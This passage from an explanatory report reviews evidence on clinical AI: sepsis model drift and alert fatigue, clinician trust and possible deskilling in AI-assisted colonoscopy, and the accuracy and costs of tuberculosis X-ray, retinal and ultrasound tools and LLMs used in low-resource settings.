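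Changes in how staff record information can also reduce accuracy. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied this in *AI Gone Astray*, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They couldn't obtain Epic's model, so they trained their own models on similar inputs from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. In October 2015 the hospital switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to their successor, ICD-10. The training data contained none of the new codes, so the models could no longer use diagnosis codes to identify patients with diabetes or heart failure.

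The AUC of one model, a neural network, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 by 2017–2019. When the researchers trained the model without diagnosis codes, its AUC fell only from 0.716 to 0.671, which suggests that the codes caused most of the loss. But the AUC of their logistic regression, the type of model Epic used at the time, fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes. The experiment shows that a change of codes can badly damage a model, but it is weak evidence that this happened to Epic's. A hospital could also have retrained the model or translated the codes.

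Clinical practice also drifts. Over the same years, the Boston staff took fewer cultures in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Because the definition of sepsis depends on when doctors order cultures, the event the model had to predict changed even if the disease didn't. Such drift may be slow, and Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in the revised model over about six months.

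### How false alarms lead to alert fatigue

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model, without local retraining, at three hospitals near Boston. Its sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6%. Those rates give the following counts for the 31,951 hospitalisations in the study:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
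|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The model wrongly flagged only about one in eight patients without sepsis, but these patients outnumbered those with sepsis 29 to 1, so there were six false alarms for every true one. If each alert takes five minutes to check, clinicians spend 34 minutes for each case of sepsis flagged. Kamran and colleagues cite a suggestion that alerts become worthwhile at a positive predictive value of about 60%. The model would need a specificity of 98.6% to reach that with the same sensitivity.

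This calculation counts each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient whose score stays high can set off repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores hour by hour, they found 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues estimated that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce alerts, but most of the rest would still be false. In Tuttle's data, a pause of that length lowered the AUC to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and the pause then silences the alerts closest to the onset.

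The usual measure of alert fatigue is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or leave without action. It was 23% for the red alerts in the Nairobi trial and 86% in the hepatitis B programme, but an override rate is hard to interpret without the positive predictive value. At the three Boston-area hospitals, clinicians who judged every flagged patient perfectly would dismiss 85.5% of the alerts, and clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts could produce a similar rate. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to check how often clinicians dismissed an alert for a patient who did have sepsis.

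### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

In defending its original model, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

The evidence for sepsis alerts in general is more encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies that measured deaths. The risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91), but admissions to intensive care did not clearly change.

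A study that compares deaths before and after installation can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes made at the same time, such as staff training, a new treatment protocol or nurses assigned to respond.

Sepsis alerts can also make death rates hard to compare, because they can change who receives the diagnosis. Suppose 140 of a hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients die in the year before installation. The next year, the hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same 140 deaths, but alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for another 250 people with milder illness, who now also meet the definition of sepsis. Five of these people die, as they would have without the alerts. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 14% to 11.6%, a relative drop of 17%, although the alerts saved no lives.

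Wong and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion and found that the share of patients with sepsis had not changed after the new model was introduced. That is reassuring about their accuracy figures, but the four systems were replacing one sepsis alert with another, and the study didn't measure the effect on deaths. A hospital could avoid the problem by counting deaths among all patients with signs of infection, whatever their diagnosis. It could deal with the other changes by showing the alerts for a randomly chosen half of these patients. Such a trial is practical, since Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial of sepsis warnings for doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department.

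### What hospitals check after installation

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that hospitals track a model's errors overall and in different groups of patients, along with missing data, the number of alerts, override rates, response times, harm to patients, and changes in coding or the mix of patients. For a sepsis model, the hospital also needs to store every score with the time of the first order for cultures, lactate or antibiotics. Otherwise it can't tell whether an alert came before or after a doctor suspected sepsis. It also needs to review some patients who never triggered an alert, because an alert log doesn't include the cases the model missed.

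Hospitals can collect much of this information most easily before clinicians see any alerts. Mass General Brigham ran the revised model for almost six months, storing the scores without showing them to anyone. Because its clinicians could not react to the alerts, their orders showed more clearly what they would have done without the model. Hospitals can also get outside help with imaging software. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes two American College of Radiology programmes, one for testing a model on a hospital's own images and another for monitoring it in use.

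Most American hospitals say they do some checking. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals in a 2024 survey used predictive AI within their electronic records. These are the shares of those hospitals that evaluated it:

| Type of evaluation | At least some models | Most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% |

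The share that tested most or all of their models for accuracy had risen from 63% in 2023. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked about evaluation with the hospital's own data. However, a single check before purchase and a careful annual study would both count as testing for accuracy. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and those that neglect testing may have been less likely to take part. The questionnaire went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. Even so, 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 18% didn't know whether anyone was monitoring them.

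Large hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to report local testing. Small independent hospitals have fewer specialists to do this testing and may depend most on the vendor's figures. In Wong's study of four systems, a threshold of 37 at Emory gave the same sensitivity as a threshold of 14 at Michigan. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and the software would not have alerted it to the mistake.

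## Trust, everyday use and loss of skill

Clinicians leave much of the advice from decision support unused. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 study groups in which average uptake was 34.2%. They reviewed 67 papers to find out why hospital clinicians accept or ignore these systems, and sorted the reasons by how long the system had been in use, from the first weeks after installation to 18 years later.

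### How use changes over the years

Some complaints came up at every stage, mainly that a system was badly designed or didn't fit the way clinicians worked. Others depended on how long the system had been in use. In the first six months, clinicians complained of lost time and too little instruction. Between seven months and a year, when they understood the system better, they began to doubt the data behind its advice and reported delays in care and new kinds of error. In papers covering the second to fifth years, clinicians often described weighing the advice against their own judgement and rejecting it when the two disagreed. After five years they had found ways around the system's limitations, which can save time but can also let errors through.

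Newton and colleagues conclude that clinicians get better at recognising a system's limits as they use it, which would make overreliance less of a worry. The evidence for this is indirect, because about half of the papers they reviewed used surveys and a third used interviews, while only 19% analysed data from the system itself. Clinicians said they rejected bad advice, but that doesn't show that the advice they rejected was actually bad.

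The early and late papers also describe different software. The early papers include studies of AI that reads chest X-rays or warns of sepsis, while those from after the fifth year are mostly about drug alerts. Hospitals may also have switched off the least popular systems by then, which would make acceptance look higher in the later papers. Hospital staff change constantly, but none of the papers examined how new staff respond to a system already in use.

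### Why officers in Nairobi ignored or welcomed AI Consult

Officers often skipped the first, on-request version of AI Consult when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues found that those who used it strongly preferred one type of request and used it at particular points in the visit.

Officers also told the researchers that they lost confidence in the tool when its answers didn't fit the case. Agweyu and colleagues believe that this minority of poor answers led officers to ignore many good ones. That is plausible, but we can't tell from interviews how often it happened, and officers had other reasons to ignore advice. Korom and colleagues found that some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even a correct alert came too late. Penda coached them to type during the visit.

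Officers who used the later, automatic version had more specific complaints. One said the tool gave a red alert for an injection even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Some said it changed its recommendations during a visit, and others asked for it to include locally available drugs. Officers who welcomed the tool said it caught small things they had overlooked, and several described it as a way to learn.

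### Stated trust and measured reliance

At the end of the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues surveyed the officers who had the tool. All 36 who responded said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial, though the 21 who didn't respond may have liked the tool less. Yet officers with the tool were still ending about one visit in five with a red alert unresolved.

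Officers' behaviour varied far more than their opinions. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of them had no visits with an unresolved red alert, while the officers with the highest rates of such visits had got worse.

An officer who leaves an alert unresolved may be right. Physicians who rated the notes found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. The colours were therefore informative, but the raters accepted more than half of the diagnoses that officers kept despite a red alert. A clinic that pushed officers to clear every alert would lead them to change some correct diagnoses.

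*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 79% of whom agreed that relying too much on AI could harm patients. Trust was lower for sicker patients, with 75% trusting AI for stable patients on a ward and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. The survey doesn't show whether they would follow the software less often in intensive care, and the earlier pilot study of mostly nurses found that lower trust need not mean less reliance.

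The same survey found that 79% of clinicians trusted AI more when they understood its output. Understanding the output is a poor basis for trust, because explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in Jabbour's experiment. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof that a tool worked safely on their own hospital's patients. This is a better basis for trust, and a local test provides it.

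Patients bring AI advice into the consultation too. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep a diary of their chatbot use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to understand medical terms, to communicate and negotiate decisions with their doctors, and for emotional support. Cao and colleagues conclude that this gave patients more power in dealing with clinicians. The study can't show how common such use is or whether the chatbots' advice was right. The researchers also told participants at the start that a chatbot doesn't replace medical care, which may have made them more cautious than other users.

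### The Polish colonoscopy study

Clinicians who come to rely on a tool may do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI can mark possible growths on the live video. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

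*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. After installation, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The study used existing records to compare examinations from the three months before installation with those on AI-free days in the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after installation. All 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

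The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

The endoscopists' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no data on inspection times.

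The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for both barely changed the result. However, the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

In the second period, examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3% (186 of 734), lower than the rate before the centres had any AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did the same in Poland, the expected rate without AI in the second period would be 25.3% ÷ 1.2, or 21.1%, close to the observed 22.4%. On this reading, something such as workload or patient mix, rather than a loss of skill, lowered detection both with and without AI.

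Budzyń and colleagues suggest, on the contrary, that exposure to AI may have made endoscopists perform worse without it. They argue that if this also happened in the comparison groups of earlier trials, those trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. The Polish figures are consistent with either explanation.

Most of the fall in detection also came from the five women endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they were highest initially, perhaps because rates that are unusually high by chance tend to be lower when measured again. That explains less well why rates fell at all four centres.

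The study doesn't show that patients came to harm. The average number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, was 0.06 per examination in both periods, but these were too rare to compare reliably.

The endoscopists had built up their skill over an average of 27.6 years, and three months is a short time to lose it. Budzyń and colleagues propose that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused without AI, which would be a change in effort more than in ability. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists who use AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. If so, some other part of the examination should have improved, but the Polish study did not measure this. They also recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records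 of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

### Studies from Japan and Norway

Two later publications found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

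| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When they worked without AI | On AI-free days in the first months of AI use | In AI-free rooms during AI use | After AI was removed |
| Change in unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over three years | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |
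| Main weakness | Workload and patients changed | Doctors may have improved with practice | No group that never used AI |

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of Japanese endoscopists. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI was introduced kept improving in the rooms without it, while the rest showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong because that study included only experienced ones.

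A February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, gives a less favourable interpretation of the Japanese data. Endoscopists in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests AI distracts endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a difference that large may mean sicker patients went to the rooms without AI. The study did not assign patients at random, and matching them on recorded characteristics can't rule this out.

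The Norwegian study counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. Less experienced endoscopists, who had performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, found such growths in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of benefit in a meta-analysis of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*.

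Once the AI was gone, researchers could not detect any of this gain in the Norwegian trainees. Their overall rate was 36.3%, but the trainees who found the most growths performed a larger share of the examinations than before. After the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a growth were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). That interval is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of nearly seven. The researchers did not adjust for differences between patients, who were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease in the final phase, both of which would raise the rate. Three of the seven trainees performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The final examinations also took place an average of 17 months after those in the first phase, and that much practice might have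 improved the trainees' performance. The study could therefore have missed a small loss of skill caused by the AI.

For the experienced endoscopists, the same comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was a temporary effect that disappears after AI is removed. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI enough to change their habits, because it had not improved their detection.

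In a review, Sánchez rates the evidence for skill loss as a signal that needs confirmation, which fairly describes the Polish result. But Sánchez identified only the Polish study as direct evidence and omitted the Japanese and Norwegian studies, which further weaken the case for skill loss.

### What a loss of skill would cost

A loss of unaided skill matters most when the tool is unavailable. In the earlier worked example, a clinician who is right 75% of the time alone reaches 84% with advice that is right 90% of the time. If long use of the tool lowers the clinician's unaided accuracy to 70%, accuracy with the tool falls to about 81%, which is still above the original 75%. Overall accuracy would fall below 75% only if the clinician saw more than 56% of patients without the tool.

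This assumes that the clinician responds to right and wrong advice as before. A clinician who has lost skill may be easier to mislead, which would reduce the tool's benefit.

Using AI in only some examinations is therefore the riskiest arrangement. After installing AI, the Polish centres used it in about half of their examinations. They found adenomas in 24% of all patients examined, with or without AI, compared with 28% before installation. If AI exposure caused the whole drop, using AI for half of the patients did more harm than good. A clinic with frequent power cuts or an unreliable internet connection could also end up using AI only part of the time, without choosing to.

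### Whether tools can teach

In Nairobi, by contrast, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that the officers who saw the alerts learned from the advice and made fewer mistakes before receiving any on a given visit.

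Some other explanations don't fit well. Penda adjusted the alert thresholds early in the study, but this would also have affected the hidden checks on the other officers' notes. Earlier alerts in the same visit might have prompted better histories, which then led to better first treatments, but first alerts about the history itself also became rarer.

Officers may have learned to write notes that satisfied the software, and this is harder to rule out. First alerts about treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is stronger evidence of learning because it reflects what officers prescribed and not only how they wrote their notes. But the officers always knew that a check was coming. They may have taken more care just to avoid a pop-up, and might have stopped if Penda had removed the tool, which it did not do during the study.

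The Polish decline and the Nairobi improvement could both be real, because the tools intervene at different moments. Colonoscopy software points to a growth while the endoscopist is still searching, which may reduce the need to search. AI Consult comments after the officer has written something, so the officer can compare a first attempt with the correction. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning clinicians to see the same advice either before or after recording their own answer, then assessing how both groups perform without it.

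To separate learning from loss of skill, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a tool for perhaps a year, then switch it off for everyone and allocate patients at random. The group that never had the tool would show how much practice, workload and patient mix had changed performance. If the clinicians who had used the tool then did worse than this group, they had lost skill by using it, and if they did better, they had learned from it. Keeping the tool off for several months would show whether either effect lasts. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, but that design is less suitable here because habits formed with AI can carry over into the period without it.

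For colonoscopy, a simple calculation suggests that detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take about 800 unaided examinations in each group, and a fall from 28% to 25% about 3,400. The trial would need more to allow for differences between endoscopists. The researchers should also time each inspection and have all the endoscopists search the same recorded videos for growths. If those who had used AI did as well as the others on the videos but worse with patients, they would have lost attentiveness rather than ability. A similar trial in Nairobi would need independent clinicians to examine the patients.

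## Field studies of low-cost tools where doctors are few

Loss of skill is a smaller worry in clinics where nobody has the skill. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, according to figures cited by Agweyu and colleagues. Cheap software appeals to clinics without a specialist because it might do a job nobody there can do now, such as reading an X-ray.

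Researchers were slow to test such tools in poorer countries. Mickan, Atherton and colleagues (2014), in *Use of handheld computers in clinical practice*, found seven randomised trials of handheld tools for clinicians, all in the United States, Canada, France or Australia. The largest had 76 participants.

### X-ray software for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is curable, but health services miss about three million of the more than ten million people who develop it each year. Min, Halton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scanned* that a chest X-ray often reveals the disease before symptoms appear, but many places have no radiologist to read one. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Staff ask people whose X-rays score above a threshold for a sputum sample, then check it for the bacterium with a molecular test such as Xpert.

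Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has conditionally recommended computer-aided detection (CAD) as an alternative to human readers in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation rests on low-certainty evidence, and WHO kept it in a later guideline (WHO, 2025). EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that in June 2025 WHO approved six products that had met its standards in an independent evaluation. The original recommendation drew on data from three products. WHO still does not recommend CAD for people under 15, and anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

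Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, tested 12 software products on X-rays from 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis confirmed from sputum. WHO's target for a triage test is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. With sensitivity set at about 90%, the two best products, Lunit and Nexus, had specificities of 68% and 67%. RADIFY, the weakest, had a specificity of only 33% at a sensitivity of 83%.

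Everyone in this sample had symptoms or an X-ray that a doctor had judged abnormal. Qin and colleagues suggest that sensitivity and specificity would therefore both be lower in the whole population. That is reasonable for sensitivity, because the sample left out people whose tuberculosis caused neither symptoms nor visible damage. But specificity should be higher in ordinary screening, because the sample also left out healthy people with clear X-rays, who are the easiest to classify.

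*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study in Uganda that screened 52,835 people with portable X-ray machines in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs. At the maker's recommended threshold of 0.5, the program qXR had an estimated sensitivity of 79.1% and specificity of 94.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised estimated sensitivity to 89.9% but reduced specificity to 83.6%.

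The specificity is well established, but the sensitivity depends on an assumption. About 83% of participants scored below 0.1, and the researchers did not ask them for sputum. They assumed that 0.1% of this group, about 44 people, had tuberculosis that Xpert would have detected, in addition to the 382 people the programme found. If the true share was 0.3%, the estimated figure for Uganda as a whole, about 132 people went undetected, and sensitivity at the lower threshold was 74.5%. The 0.3% figure is probably too high, since people with clear X-rays should have less tuberculosis than the general population.

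### Why each site needs its own threshold

A CAD score is not a probability, and the same number means different things in different products. These are the results for five products in the South African study, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Product | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.07 | 67.7% | 80.2% |
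| Nexus | 0.48 | 67.1% | 89.1% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.23 | 62.7% | 86.0% |
| qXR | 0.18 | 62.3% | 80.6% |
| CAD4TB | 0.03 | 55.7% | 64.0% |

A programme that switched from Nexus to CAD4TB and left the threshold at 0.5 would go from missing one case in nine to missing more than one in three.

The same threshold also gives different results in different populations. In an earlier evaluation of the same version of CAD4TB, a threshold of 0.5 gave about 90% sensitivity, compared with 64% in South Africa. Populations differ in how many people have had tuberculosis before, which affects accuracy because the disease leaves scars that resemble a new infection. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR correctly ruled out tuberculosis in 87% of uninfected South Africans who had never had the disease, but in only 37% of those who had.

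The chance of a positive sputum test at a given score also depends on age and sex. In Uganda, a man under 40 with a score of 0.47 and a woman of 40 or over with a score of 0.89 each had about a 2% chance. Sung and colleagues tried separate thresholds for each age and sex group. At the same specificity, sensitivity rose from 75.0% to 76.9%, a small gain that was barely significant.

When software screens X-rays for tuberculosis, the laboratory's capacity may constrain the choice of referral threshold before accuracy does. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila. Its mobile unit could X-ray 87 people a day, but the laboratory could accept only 30 samples from people the software flagged. The team first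 ran the software, CAD4TB, on 641 old X-rays and found that a threshold of about 27 out of 100 would refer 35% of people, the same share as the project's radiologists had referred. It started at 25 to miss fewer cases. Within two weeks referrals exceeded the laboratory's limit, and the team raised the threshold to 28 and eventually to 32.

| | Threshold 28 | Threshold 32 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 7,994 | 5,658 |
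| Referred by the software | 32.6% | 24.7% |
| Positive among those tested | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| Cases found per 1,000 screened | 49 | 42 |

With the higher threshold, the project ran about 80 fewer tests and found seven fewer cases for every 1,000 people screened. The drop in cases could be due to chance, or the people screened in the later months may have been healthier. The number of cases missed at either threshold is unknown, because people with low scores gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist was concerned.

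WHO has a toolkit for setting thresholds more rigorously, but it requires a research study that many programmes can't afford. The Manila method is much easier, but matching the radiologists' referral rate doesn't ensure that the software refers the right people.

### What it costs to find one case

In a hypothetical example with invented prices, a programme screens 1,000 people, 2% of whom have tuberculosis, using software that exactly meets WHO's target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The software flags 312 people, 18 of whom have tuberculosis, and misses two others who have it. At $1 per reading and $10 per confirmatory test, the programme spends $4,120, or $229 for each case it finds. If the readings were free, it would still spend $173 per case found.

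| | 70% specificity | 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 312 | 116 |
| Cost per case found, with readings at $1 | $229 | $120 |
| Cost per case found, with free readings | $173 | $64 |

Reducing false alarms therefore saves more than making the software free. Prevalence has an even larger effect. If only 0.5% of the people screened had tuberculosis, each case would cost $896 at the lower specificity.

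The software can still be good value. Giving all 1,000 people the confirmatory test would cost $10,000, or $500 for each of the 20 cases, assuming the test is never wrong. Finding the two cases the software would miss would cost an extra $2,940 each.

The example leaves out the cost of taking the X-rays. If the machine, its power supply, an internet connection and the staff to run it cost $20,000 a year, and the programme screened 5,000 people in that time, this would add $4 per person and $222 per case, about as much as the readings and tests together. If the programme screened only 1,000 people, the added cost would be $1,111 per case. In Manila, the project also bought two more Xpert machines, hired two technicians, and sent a radiologist and a radiographer to the Netherlands to learn the system before they trained the local team.

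A diagnosis helps the patient only if treatment follows, and treatment adds the cost of several months of medicines and follow-up. If a quarter of the people diagnosed in the example never started treatment, the cost per person treated would rise from $229 to $305.

Published economic studies have found the software better value than existing practice. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis from the Philippines in which screening with AI cost 43,376 pesos for each year of healthy life gained, 9% less than the 47,667 pesos with human readers. A modest saving is plausible because changing who reads the X-ray leaves most other costs in place. The review also cites an Indian assessment in which AI found more cases than routine care and cost less.

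Such results depend on the accuracy the researchers assume. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* (Raval, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared qXR and another program with radiologists in India, using accuracy figures from earlier publications. A clinic with a badly chosen threshold would not get the same value.

Where there is no radiologist, comparing the software with asking people about symptoms is more useful. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* made this comparison in Nigeria and found that portable X-rays with AI detected more cases at a lower cost per case.

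### Automatic reading of retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. A clinic without an eye doctor could offer these examinations using a camera and software that reads the images.

Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial of the IDx-DR classifier in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye damage at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs for IDx-DR after four hours of training. For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider and more detailed images, which specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded.

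The software detected more than mild eye damage with 87.2% sensitivity (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and 90.7% specificity (88.3% to 92.7%). It gave a result for 96.1% of participants. American regulators relied on this trial when they allowed the software to report results without a doctor's review. About 24% of participants had this level of damage, so roughly three in four positive results were correct. At a prevalence of 10%, only about half would be correct.

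Google's system for reading retinal photographs looked at least as promising in the laboratory. On stored images from Thailand's national screening programme, it detected 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, while the programme's graders detected 74%. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then observed nurses using it in 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020.

In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images as too poor to read. Many clinics had no properly darkened room for photography. The system referred patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy, and for some that meant a long journey and time off work. The clinics also had to upload each image to a remote server, so when one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

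A patient whose image the software rejects gets no diagnosis from it, though the study did not find that it misread good images. If the software could read photographs from only 79% of patients, and its sensitivity on those was 97%, screening would find only 77% of the people with the disease, unless those with unreadable photographs reached a specialist. Accepting lower-quality images would reduce rejections but probably increase mistakes.

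Later results from Thailand were better. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites. The software detected sight-threatening disease with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity. Retina specialists who reviewed the images had lower sensitivity (84.8%) and almost the same specificity. The system could work well in ordinary clinics with suitable cameras, connections and staff.

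An immediate result may also help patients get to a specialist. Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues tested this in Rwanda with 275 people who needed a referral. Among those who received the AI's result at the clinic, 51.5% attended the eye appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited several days for a human grader's report. The difference was barely statistically significant.

### Ultrasound by beginners

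Ultrasound is harder to automate than photography, because the operator normally has to find the right view before measuring anything. Jeffrey Stringer and colleagues avoided this step in a 2024 *JAMA* study by having people with no ultrasound training move a cheap, battery-powered probe across a pregnant woman's abdomen in a fixed pattern, without interpreting the picture. An AI model then estimated the age of the pregnancy from the recording. Clinicians need this figure to recognise a premature birth or a baby that is growing too slowly.

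The researchers enrolled 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and checked each estimate against an early scan that had dated the pregnancy precisely. Between 14 and 28 weeks, the beginners' estimates were wrong by 3.2 days on average, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers using full-size machines. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.1 days in the beginners' favour to 0.5 days in the sonographers'. The beginners' estimates were correct to within a week for 90.7% of women, and the sonographers' for 92.5%.

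For this one measurement, a beginner with the tool could do almost as well as a specialist. The study included only women carrying a single baby with no known abnormality, and the tool did not assess other problems that a sonographer looks for, such as a badly placed placenta.

### Language models for health workers in Rwanda

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who have little formal clinical training and follow national decision rules. Some have the rules on a phone app, but the rules' fixed questions may not fit a patient with unusual symptoms, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*.

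*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on questions about typical patients, which 101 frontline health workers recorded in Kinyarwanda. Local GPs, nurses and five LLMs answered them, and experts rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, including omissions and understanding of the local context. Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 on the questions in English translation, 0.83 points higher than the GPs. The usable models scored about 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still did better than the clinicians.

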